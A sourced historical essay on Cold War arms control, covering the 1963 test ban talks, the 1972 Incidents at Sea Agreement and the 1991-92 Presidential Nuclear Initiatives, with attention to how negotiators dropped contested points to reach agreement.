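**The use of nuclear weapons in war.** With the clause on peaceful explosions gone, Article I banned nuclear weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion". Ball later explained that the phrase covered peaceful explosions because they were hard to tell from weapon tests. But officials in Washington worried that senators might read it as a ban on using nuclear weapons in war, and Kennedy's advisers discussed it at length on 23 and 24 July. Harriman's delegation thought reopening the text would cause more trouble than the phrase itself.

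Rusk settled on an oral statement. On 25 July Harriman told Gromyko that the treaty did not limit a country's right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence. Gromyko, who "looked baffled", replied that the treaty dealt with tests. The exchange gave the administration an answer if a senator asked about that right.

On 15 July Khrushchev handed over a draft non-aggression pact together with his draft treaty. Harriman and Hailsham replied that their allies would have to approve the pact. West Germany in particular feared that signing a pact with the Warsaw Pact countries might amount to recognising East Germany. On 17 July Harriman asked for a clause protecting Western access to West Berlin. Gromyko objected strongly, and according to Harriman's *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*, he said five days later that linking the pact to Berlin would bury it.

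By 23 July the Soviets had stopped insisting that a non-aggression pact accompany the treaty, and the matter went into the communiqué instead. Harriman was inclined to accept Soviet wording there in return, but Kennedy told him to hold out for wording that committed Washington only to further discussion with its allies, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* for that day. Harriman had meanwhile stopped pressing his own proposal on the spread of nuclear weapons, because Khrushchev and Gromyko showed no interest and might have responded by bringing up American weapons in Europe.

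The treaty was open to all states, but the three original parties did not all recognise the same governments. Moscow did not recognise Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan, and neither Washington nor London recognised East Germany. The three were also to act as depositaries, the governments that receive other countries' ratifications, and a depositary that accepted a ratification might seem to recognise the government that sent it.

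This nearly delayed the treaty on the last day. Harriman had sent Gromyko a letter proposing a procedure, and Gromyko's reply rejected Chiang's right to join. Harriman said his position in the Senate would be impossible if the Americans held such a letter. According to Harriman's account in *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25*, each man took back his own letter. Hailsham, whom nobody had consulted about the letters, was angry.

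They settled the matter without writing anything to each other. A government could deposit its ratification with a depositary that recognised it, and the other two depositaries did not have to accept notice of the ratification. Neither side would publicly challenge the other's decision. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, read the formula to Bundy over the telephone, and Bundy consulted Kennedy. According to *Harriman’s Personal Notes on Meeting with Gromyko, July 25*, Bundy answered, "Okay—when will you initial it?" The delegations initialled the treaty that day.

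The formula worked as intended. The Press' *TEST-BAN SIGNING* (1963) reported that in August the Soviet Union told Britain that East Germany had signed, and that Britain refused to accept the notice. The treaty went ahead despite the refusal.

### The Senate and the Joint Chiefs

The foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. Kennedy still needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could have lost him the vote. In April they had argued that the United States needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead in nuclear weapons.

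Leaving out underground tests also helped the treaty win support in Washington. As Rusk told Kennedy on 24 July, many of the arguments senators had prepared against a full ban no longer applied, because the treaty did not require inspections for underground tests. The weapons laboratories could also keep working. Kennedy promised the Chiefs an aggressive programme of underground tests, more money for the laboratories and better equipment for monitoring Soviet compliance, and they supported the treaty. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing for larger underground tests in August, before the Senate had voted.

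The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, after almost three weeks of debate. It entered into force on 10 October, when the three governments exchanged their ratifications.

The same promises would have made a full ban impossible. The underground tests that the treaty left out were difficult to verify, but they were also the tests that both governments' weapons programmes could most easily make do with. Forecasters should therefore be careful about attributing the speed of the Moscow talks only to the removal of the inspection problem. If either military had depended entirely on atmospheric tests, removing that problem might not have been enough for a quick agreement.

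### What happened to testing and fallout

By Kimball and Boese's count, the four nuclear powers held a record 178 tests in 1962, the year before the treaty. After 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere.

France and China refused to sign. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s and 23 Chinese ones between 1964 and 1980. Together that is about 73 tests in some 16 years, compared with 231 by the three signatories in the six years from 1953 to 1958. Test counts are an imperfect measure of fallout, since one large explosion can release more than many small ones, but the countries that had produced most of the fallout had stopped testing in the atmosphere.

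Estimates of the harm from fallout are uncertain. Burr and Montford report that a US government study completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from tests in the 1950s to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. The study suggests how much harm another decade of open-air testing might have done, though it does not show how many lives the treaty saved.

Underground testing continued for three more decades. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the two superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground tests routine. The treaty also did not stop new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and India, Israel and Pakistan later built their own.

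Khrushchev had predicted part of this when he told Harriman on 15 July that both countries had already tested enough to go on building weapons, so the arms race would not stop. The treaty's failure to slow that race is a fair criticism of Kennedy's larger hopes, but it doesn't show the negotiators misunderstood what they were signing.

Defenders also credit the treaty with opening the way to later agreements. By the end of 1963, the two governments had outlined an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. They signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The test ban probably made both easier by showing that Washington and Moscow could conclude a nuclear treaty. It was not the only cause, though, because Rusk had begun exploring an agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons in December 1962, seven months before the Moscow talks.

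Agreement on underground tests came much more slowly. The treaty's preamble, reproduced in the University of Oslo's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), commits the original parties to seeking an end to all nuclear weapon tests. But public pressure for a full ban weakened once fallout declined, as Kimball and Boese point out. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a limit on the size of underground tests until the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. In January 1991 the parties to the 1963 treaty met to consider extending it to underground tests, and the United States made clear that it would block the change, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Diplomats finished a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

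Critics can blame the 1963 treaty for this delay only if a full ban was possible at the time. It was not possible in July, when Khrushchev refused even one inspection. Their case is stronger for the preceding winter, when Moscow was offering three inspections and Kennedy might have accepted five. Even then, the two governments would have had to agree on what inspectors could do, and Kennedy would have had to persuade the Senate that so few inspections were enough.

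## An agreement on conduct: the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

On 25 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a set of rules for warships and military aircraft that meet on or over the high seas. As in the test-ban talks, the negotiators succeeded by dropping a point they could not agree on, in this case how close the ships and aircraft could come to each other. The two navies then ran the agreement themselves, and their admirals met every year to review complaints.

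### Collisions and close passes

In the early Cold War, most of the dangerous encounters happened in the air. More than a hundred American and Soviet airmen died in them between 1945 and 1960, according to the naval historian David Winkler, whose book is the subject of the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018). From the mid-1960s, the growing Soviet navy operated far from its coasts, and its ships began to harass American carrier groups. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, dazzled American crews with searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously around carriers that were launching aircraft or taking on supplies.

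On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer collided with the USS *Walker*, which was hunting submarines with an American task force in the Sea of Japan. Another Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker* the next day. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, proposed that the government consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea. It crashed while attempting another, killing the whole crew (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

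American official statements always blamed the Russians for incidents at sea, but Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy in the early 1970s, admitted that "it took two to play the game". He had taken part himself in 1962, as captain of a destroyer facing a Soviet frigate in the Baltic. His Soviet counterpart, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, complained that American warplanes shadowed Soviet cargo ships to intimidate them. Winkler quotes both men in a paper published in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

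### Two and a half years without an answer

The United States proposed talks on "safety on the sea" on 16 April 1968. The Federation of American Scientists puts the proposal in March, but Winkler gives an exact day and cites a State Department record. The Soviet government did not take up the offer for two and a half years, even after the bomber crashed near the *Essex*.

On 10 November 1970 Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet foreign ministry told Boris Klosson, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, that "competent organs" were ready to talk. He suggested meeting in Moscow early in 1971. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean, killing Soviet sailors. The Hampton Roads museum presents the acceptance as a response to that collision. Winkler doubts this because no government bureaucracy reacts overnight.

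Klosson offered another explanation. In October an American general, Edward Scherrer, had landed in Soviet Armenia by mistake when his plane hit bad weather, and the Soviet authorities had held him for almost three weeks. Klosson thought the Soviets might want to repair some of the damage with a friendly gesture involving the military. Winkler accepts that the incident may explain the timing but looks for the reasons elsewhere.

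The Soviets may have wanted an agreement partly because their captains were inexperienced. Robert Congdon, a member of the American delegation in 1971, recalled a senior Soviet officer telling him that the navy had given its new missile ships to men in their early thirties. The officer feared that some of them lacked the maturity and shiphandling skill for the job. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown quickly and was vulnerable to Western harassment. An agreement would also make the Soviet navy, long the junior service, the only branch of the Soviet forces with a direct relationship to its American counterpart.

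These explanations are plausible but rest mainly on what American participants remembered, in Congdon's case 20 years later. McKinney (2019), in a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, notes that the book uses virtually no Russian sources. This evidence does not show which motive was decisive in Moscow, or why the Soviet government did not act on it until 1970.

### Two rounds of talks

The United States was not ready to meet in early 1971. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), dated 19 February, ordered a study of the issues, including the military and intelligence factors. *NSDM List 2*, an index of presidential decision memoranda, dates President Nixon's decision on the talks to 26 May. That was more than six months after the Soviet acceptance, and the delegations did not meet until the autumn.

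Accounts of the first round give different dates. The Federation of American Scientists puts it on 1 October 1971, but better evidence suggests mid-October. The historian Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, places it in the week when the two governments announced Nixon's visit to Moscow. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV, Soviet Union*, dates that announcement to 12 October. Winkler writes that the American delegation visited Leningrad on the weekend of 16–17 October.

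Each round lasted nine days, according to Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, so the Moscow round probably opened between 11 and 15 October and ran into the following week. The Federation of American Scientists dates the second round, in Washington, to 17 May 1972. That was more likely the round's last day than its first, because a nine-day round starting then would have ended on the day the agreement was signed in Moscow.

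John Warner, the under secretary of the Navy, led the American side. His hosts assured him on arrival that he would not face the usual hindrances, because their navy was running the visit. By the end of the first round, the two delegation heads had signed a provisional understanding, subject to approval by their governments. It covered all the major American objectives.

Warner got this far partly because the Soviet delegation agreed to postpone discussion of how military aircraft behave towards each other, a subject he had no authority to discuss. He warned that Moscow would expect some progress on it before giving final approval. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, advised Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that a formal agreement was probably in the American interest. But Sonnenfeldt wanted another study first, to protect the Navy's operations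 and intelligence gathering.

In *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, Kissinger (1971) ordered that study on 11 November and gave the departments until 8 December. He also asked whether the result should be an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between the two governments. The governments chose an intergovernmental agreement but left the navies to carry out most of it. Under the final text, pilots must also be careful when they approach the other side's aircraft, so the negotiators evidently covered some of the postponed subject in May.

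Nixon's trip gave the second round a deadline, and McKinney thinks the announcement of the visit lent the talks urgency and legitimacy. Warner, by then secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement during the summit, which also produced the first limits on strategic missiles. The signing came a little over seven months after the first meeting and just over four years after the American proposal.

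### General rules instead of distances

The Soviet delegation wanted the agreement to set a numerical minimum distance between ships and aircraft. The US Navy objected because this would have made it harder to observe Soviet ships closely, and because American intelligence officers thought the Soviet Union would lose less by it. The US Navy opened its ships to visitors during hundreds of port calls overseas, while foreigners had far fewer chances to look at a Soviet warship. Washington also worried about setting a precedent for the international law of the sea negotiations then under way.

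The two sides settled on general rules of conduct, and the Americans agreed that the Soviets could raise the question of fixed distances again later. The Soviets did so at later annual reviews, and the United States refused each time. Some of the Americans at those meetings later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal was probably benign and addressed a real safety concern. It would have suited a navy that was worried about its young captains, since an inexperienced officer can follow a fixed distance more easily than an instruction to be careful.

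Russia has kept the Soviet position. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the defence committee of the Russian parliament, complained that the agreement did not specify "the distance of approach". Moss thinks the United States should reconsider, at least for aircraft. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 attack jet flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, at an altitude of 300 feet and a speed of more than 500 knots. An American captain in that position has to judge in seconds whether the pilot means to attack, and general wording about prudence is little help. Radar and satellite navigation also let crews measure distances far more easily now than in 1972.

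Leaving out the numbers made the agreement possible in two short rounds, but it also left more room for dispute. Under a rule to keep "well clear", the two sides could argue about every encounter, whereas with a limit of 500 metres they could argue only about the measurement. They therefore needed a forum for these disputes.

Smith reports that the negotiators also left out encounters between submarines at American insistence. The likely reason is secrecy, since a submarine's value depends on the other side not knowing where it is. A captain who signalled his presence, or a government that complained about a close underwater encounter, would reveal the submarine's location. The only rule on submerged submarines requires ships exercising with them to show a signal that warns other vessels.

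### What the navies agreed to do

The agreement first requires captains to follow the international rules for preventing collisions, the "rules of the road" that apply to all ships. Most of its other rules address specific things the two navies had been doing to each other.

| Practice before 1972 | Rule in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at ships | No simulated attacks, whether by ships or by aircraft |
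| Dazzling a ship's crew with searchlights | No lighting up the bridge of a passing ship |
| Firing flares at ships | No launching of objects towards passing ships |
| Disrupting carrier groups at work | No hindering of formations, or of ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies |
| Following ships closely to gather intelligence | Surveillance ships keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and do not embarrass or endanger the ship they are watching |
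| Flying low over ships | Pilots approach with the greatest caution, perform no aerobatics over ships and drop nothing hazardous near them |

The rule on surveillance ships lets them spy but requires them to do it safely. The US Navy could accept that because it wanted to keep watching Soviet ships too.

Ships in sight of each other must use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. Formations may not manoeuvre in areas of heavy traffic. Each side also gives public notice, usually three to five days in advance, of any planned action on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

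### Complaints from one navy to the other

The two governments had protested incidents for years through diplomatic notes, and the more serious cases went to the United Nations and the International Court of Justice. Moscow could veto a censure in the Security Council and did not accept the court's jurisdiction, and the incidents continued. Under the agreement, a navy with a complaint takes it to the naval attaché at the other side's embassy. Delegations of naval officers then discuss the year's incidents at an annual review, which the two countries take turns hosting.

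The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, Vice Admiral John Weinel, the head of the American delegation, told his officers beforehand to take no interest in secrets, to listen as much as they talked and to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right. The meeting produced a protocol, signed on 22 May, that extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. This partly addressed Gorshkov's complaint about American aircraft and Soviet merchantmen.

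The USS *Harlan County* case shows how a complaint moved through this system. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent this landing ship to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises. The Americans counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin, but two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

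The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May, and Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it. On 29 April one of his vice admirals asked the Defense Department to approve a 90-day delay if Hayward wanted one. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. He said a delay would let the Soviets claim that Washington had breached the agreement and that the two sides had to renegotiate it. The review was also the agreement's means of dealing with violations. The department did not approve a delay, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow discussing the *Harlan County*.

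The Americans showed their displeasure by declining lavish social events outside the capital. Their Soviet hosts, somewhat hurt, kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Winkler describes the episode in detail in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, but does not report what the Soviet delegation said about the incidents at sea. The case is good evidence that the channel stayed open when relations were poor, but weaker evidence that a complaint changed conduct at sea.

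A case from 1983 is better evidence of that. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner KAL 007 near Sakhalin Island, and the Soviet navy then interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreck. The United States protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped, according to the admiral commanding the US Pacific Fleet. At the review the following May, another American admiral found the Soviet officers open about what their ships had done and anxious to save the agreement.

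In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that some patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at a review. The US Navy had also changed how its pilots flew alongside Soviet bombers. Lehman belonged to the Reagan administration, which was deeply suspicious of agreements with Moscow, so his praise carries some weight.

The officers could speak frankly partly because they kept the meetings out of the news. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled in a U.S. Naval Institute article that a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and said the man would be punished. Schoette called this unheard of in arms control talks. Such an admission is easier to make in a closed room of naval officers than in an exchange of diplomatic notes. The Soviet navy also had reason to keep the meetings going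 because no other Soviet service had anything like them.

### How much the incidents fell

Pedrozo says that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, the figure that writers quote most readily. He took it from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one.

According to Bogart's review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, the book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, an average of about nine a year. Even if all of them had happened in the last five years of that period, the average would be only 50 a year, half of Pedrozo's starting figure. The two counts clearly define incidents differently, so a forecaster should not treat the 60 per cent fall as a precise result.

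The drop in incidents is more certain than its size. Winkler, Lehman and the Hampton Roads museum all describe a large drop during the 1970s. The museum also reports that incidents rose again in the 1980s, especially after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, although Lehman said in 1985 that they were still "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

Other changes in those years would probably have reduced the number of collisions even without the agreement. Relations between the two governments improved in the early 1970s, and the United States withdrew from Vietnam, where many of the earlier encounters had taken place. The young Soviet captains also gained experience.

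The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 helps separate these causes, because tension was high and the fleets were close together. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. He partly credits the agreement, which seems fair. It was only 17 months old, and the two navies had held their first review that spring.

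### Safer, but not friendlier

The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang is more sceptical. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, he argues from American records that each government cared more about reducing incidents in the way that best suited its other aims than about solving a shared safety problem. He says the agreement did not ease the tension between the two countries and "merely changed the form of confrontation".

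The history of the negotiations supports the first part of his argument. The United States rejected minimum distances to protect its intelligence gathering and insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. The Soviet navy probably wanted the standing that came with American recognition.

The second part is also true, but it is a weaker criticism than it sounds. The two fleets went on following each other around the world for about another 17 years, which the agreement allowed as long as they did not ram each other. Ending the rivalry would have taken a much larger agreement, which the two governments could not have negotiated in two rounds of nine days.

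Winkler, who judges the agreement by what happened at sea, is much more favourable. His dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that the channels between the two navies changed their behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy had. He is a leading expert on the subject but not a detached observer. He worked on the agreement for the US Navy as a reservist, and his evidence comes overwhelmingly from the American side. McKinney notes that readers still do not know whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault.

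An incident in the Black Sea fits both accounts. On 12 February 1988 the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of innocent passage, and Soviet warships rammed both of them. The agreement covers only the high seas, so it did not clearly apply. Much as one would expect from Zhang's argument, the confrontation had moved to waters that the rules did not cover.

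The navies discussed it at that summer's review anyway. A Soviet admiral called the American operations "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage. In return, by McKinney's account, the United States tacitly accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate the right in this way.

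Other countries have copied the arrangement. By 1996 Russia had similar agreements with 11 other countries, including Britain, France and Japan. The United States and China signed a looser maritime consultation agreement in 1998.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia inherited the agreement from the Soviet Union, and the reviews continued, though sometimes with gaps of several years. The two navies met in Rhode Island in July 2017 and in Moscow in July 2018. They met in Moscow again on 25 May 2021, the forty-ninth anniversary of the signing, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

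Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months later. Winkler, writing around the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in May 2022, expected no celebrations. He thought the war could justify withdrawing from some of the Western agreements with Russia, but he argued for keeping them because the 1972 negotiators had wanted rules for this kind of period. He did not report that Washington or Moscow had withdrawn.

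It is unclear whether the two navies have held a review since the invasion. If the reviews have stopped, the rules lose much of their value even while they remain in force, because officers used the reviews to work out what phrases like "well clear" meant in practice.

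## Matching unilateral steps: the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would scrap or store most types of its tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range arms meant for use on battlefields and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. The two governments had not negotiated the cuts beforehand, which saved more time than negotiators had saved in 1963 and 1972 by dropping the points they could not agree on.

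### An arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had described this approach 30 years earlier. Negotiations seemed futile because each superpower matched the other's military moves, but Osgood thought the same tendency could also serve peace. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported a talk in which he defined a unilateral initiative as a peaceful act that the other side can match with an equivalent one. For example, Washington might withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first.

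Osgood called his policy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives to reduce tension, and said it was "more like courtship than marriage". He set out its ground rules in a 1962 book, and the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of them. The country that goes first should choose steps its opponent can't predict, announce them publicly before carrying them out, and invite a response. It should be sincere, spread its steps over several fields, and keep going for a considerable time even without a response. It should take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates.

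President Kennedy's speech of June 1963, with its promise on atmospheric tests, is the usual early example of GRIT. Five days later, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. But Kennedy may not have been following Osgood, since his adviser McGeorge Bundy said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT. Sarah Bidgood, who credits both Kennedy and George H. W. Bush with using the approach, notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book sent by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

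Critics doubted that the method would work between real governments. Horowitz argued in *Unilateral Initiatives* in the mid-1960s that success depended on Moscow being willing and able to follow American steps, and that workers in arms factories would fear for their jobs. By 1991 these objections were much weaker, because the Soviet Union needed to save money and American officers wanted to be rid of some of the weapons.

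Bush's initiative followed Osgood's GRIT rules only in part. Bush surprised Moscow, made his plans public and asked for a response, but he began with very large cuts instead of increasing the risk gradually, and he limited the initiative to military matters. GRIT describes what happened better than it explains why, because the officers who drew up the list had orders to produce proposals and spent little time on motives or goals.

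### Why Washington acted in September 1991

*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) gives the most detailed account and draws on interviews with the American officials involved. Koch begins with the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989. Six months later Bush cancelled a new short-range missile for Europe and a programme to modernise nuclear artillery there. In July 1990 the NATO allies called for removing nuclear artillery from Europe, but only through an agreement with Moscow. A Pentagon review completed in April 1991 found that the United States had far more strategic weapons than it needed to deter the Soviet Union.

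On 19 August 1991 a hard-line group tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within two days, but American officials did not know who had controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal in the meantime. Corin reports that US intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces during the coup. Several republics were also about to become independent with nuclear weapons on their soil. These weapons included 3,429 strategic warheads, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). Tactical warheads worried American officials more, because they were smaller, easier to move and spread over many sites.

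The fear had some basis. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Sokov and Potter describe how the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a nationalist coalition with an armed wing, tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. But the Soviet military shared the concern and had already begun moving tactical weapons back to Russia. Corin thinks many of the American fears were exaggerated in hindsight, since by early 1991 only Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan still had such weapons. But those were the republics Washington was most worried about.

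Many American commanders no longer wanted the weapons either. Some countries refused to let nuclear-armed ships into their ports, and naval officers thought the weapons weren't worth the special procedures they required on board. After German unification, short-range missiles based in West Germany would have exploded on German territory if fired. South Korea was suggesting that the United States remove its nuclear weapons. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, feared that North Korea would see a withdrawal from Korea alone as the start of an American retreat, a problem that a worldwide withdrawal avoided.

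Earlier in September 1991, the Senate had voted against funding two mobile missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers. Bush cancelled all three on 27 September, so this part of his offer gave up programmes he was already likely to lose.

### Three weeks of drafting

Scowcroft and Bush discussed the idea over the Labor Day weekend at Bush's family home in Maine. On 5 September Bush told his National Security Council that he wanted a dramatic set of proposals. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, had doubts about going further. In the spring he and the heads of the four armed services had opposed General Colin Powell's plan to scrap nuclear artillery, but they now knew the president would not accept a refusal.

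Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the job to Brigadier General Gary Curtin, who had represented the Joint Chiefs at the START talks. Curtin met officers from the four services the next morning. At first they wanted to hold weapons back to trade with the Soviet Union later, as in a normal negotiation. Curtin told them that Powell wanted measures the United States could carry out at once. The group finished the package within days, and to their surprise Powell endorsed all of it.

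Cheney then showed it to a few of his civilian staff, who agreed to withdraw the ground and naval weapons but wanted to keep a good part of both in storage. Cheney compromised, proposing to destroy all the ground-launched weapons but only about half of the naval ones. His staff, who disliked formal arms control because it took too long and led each side to keep weapons as bargaining chips, also added the challenge to Moscow to do the same. Until then, the White House and the military had considered only American cuts.

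Very few people knew about the plan. The CIA supplied figures on Soviet forces without being told why. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose experts would normally have written the proposals, learned of it a few days before the speech, when they had to help deliver the news. The allies had even less notice, as Bush's letters reached selected heads of government on the morning of 27 September. He then telephoned the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, as well as Gorbachev and Yeltsin.

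Gorbachev told Bush that his answer was positive, but only in principle, because much still needed clarifying. The two men then worked out how Bush would describe the Soviet reaction on television, which was the closest they came to negotiating a text.

Bush said in his speech that starting talks on short-range weapons would "only perpetuate these systems while we engage in lengthy negotiations". Negotiating START had taken almost a decade. The day after the speech, crews at all 11 US strategic bomber bases climbed into the aircraft on alert and taxied them away. For the first time in over 30 years, the United States had no bombers waiting to take off with nuclear weapons.

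### Gorbachev's answer and the second exchange

On 5 October an American delegation landed in Moscow to urge the Soviet government to respond. Soon after it arrived, the Soviet foreign ministry handed the delegation's leader the speech Gorbachev would give that evening. According to Koch, even the most optimistic American official had not expected such a fast and broad reply.

Gorbachev had several reasons to hurry. A CIA paper of November 1991, which World History Commons summarises, suggested he was acting mainly for an American audience, to restore his standing as a leader after the coup. Sokov and Potter agree he wanted to improve his position with Bush, but they put control of the weapons first and add that Moscow needed the savings even more than Washington did. Koch points out that the republics would give up weapons more willingly if Moscow promised to destroy the weapons instead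 of adding them to Russia's arsenal. Gorbachev may also have found the proposals easy to accept because, as the National Security Archive (2016) notes, Bush had taken up ideas Gorbachev had put forward years earlier.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Bush announced more cuts in his State of the Union address on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, replied on television the next day. This time Bush dealt only with strategic weapons, and most of his measures came from routine work on the defence budget. For example, he ended production of the B-2 bomber after 20 aircraft and stopped buying the Peacekeeper missile. He also proposed a formal agreement on land-based missiles with several warheads, which became START II. Yeltsin seems to have had more warning than Gorbachev had in September, which makes his one-day reply less remarkable.

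### What each leader pledged

| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Bush, 28 January 1992 | Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy "a portion" | Nothing new | Repeat Gorbachev's pledges; destroy half of the air-defence warheads |
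| Naval tactical weapons | Remove all from ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy "many" and store the rest | Remove all from the same forces; destroy "a portion" and store the rest | Nothing new | Destroy a third |
| Air-delivered tactical weapons | Cancel a planned missile; keep existing bombs | No cuts; store all those with front-line units if Washington does too | Nothing new | Destroy half; store the rest if Washington does too |
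| Alert levels | Take all strategic bombers off alert, with the missiles due for retirement under START | Take bombers and 503 land-based missiles off alert; keep rail-mobile missiles at their bases | Nothing new | Report about 600 missiles off alert; cut submarine patrols further after halving them |

Some pledges that looked alike had very different effects. Gorbachev gave up nothing by taking his bombers off alert, because the Soviet Union did not routinely keep them on alert. Bush had asked him to confine his mobile missiles to their bases instead. Gorbachev agreed to do this for the missiles on trains but promised nothing about those on trucks. The American decision to take old missiles off alert was also largely symbolic, since the Air Force could have put them back on alert just as quickly.

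The two sides differed most over aircraft weapons. Gorbachev's offer to store all the air-delivered nuclear weapons of front-line units would have required the United States to remove its last nuclear weapons from Europe, which Washington and most of its allies would not accept. NATO still decided later in October to reduce its nuclear bombs in Europe, from about 1,400 to 700 according to press reports. Sokov and Potter list a two-thirds cut in nuclear bombs among Bush's September pledges, but his speech contains no such promise.

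Gorbachev also proposed that both countries destroy all their naval tactical weapons. Many US Navy officers would have liked this, but Cheney had already decided to destroy half, and nobody in Washington wanted to reopen the question. Almost 19 years later, the United States decided to retire its last nuclear cruise missiles for ships and submarines. Gorbachev also stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a year, but Bush did not stop US tests.

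Accounts differ on whether Moscow wanted to turn the pledges into a treaty. Sokov and Potter write that Gorbachev proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, and that the United States was not prepared to negotiate one. In the translation of his speech that Koch reprints, Gorbachev offers only consultations on procedures and timing. He may have proposed a treaty elsewhere, but it can't have been a condition of his cuts, because he announced them without waiting for an answer.

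### What happened to the weapons

The United States brought about 1,700 artillery shells and missile warheads home from Europe and destroyed them, along with another 400 already on American soil. It removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea and from its surface ships. By July 1992 the only American nuclear weapons left in Europe were bombs for aircraft. American officials had planned to finish the dismantling by 1998, but they extended the deadline twice and finished in 2003. Although the announcements took only weeks, the dismantling took 12 years, partly because the United States could take apart only a limited number of warheads at a time.

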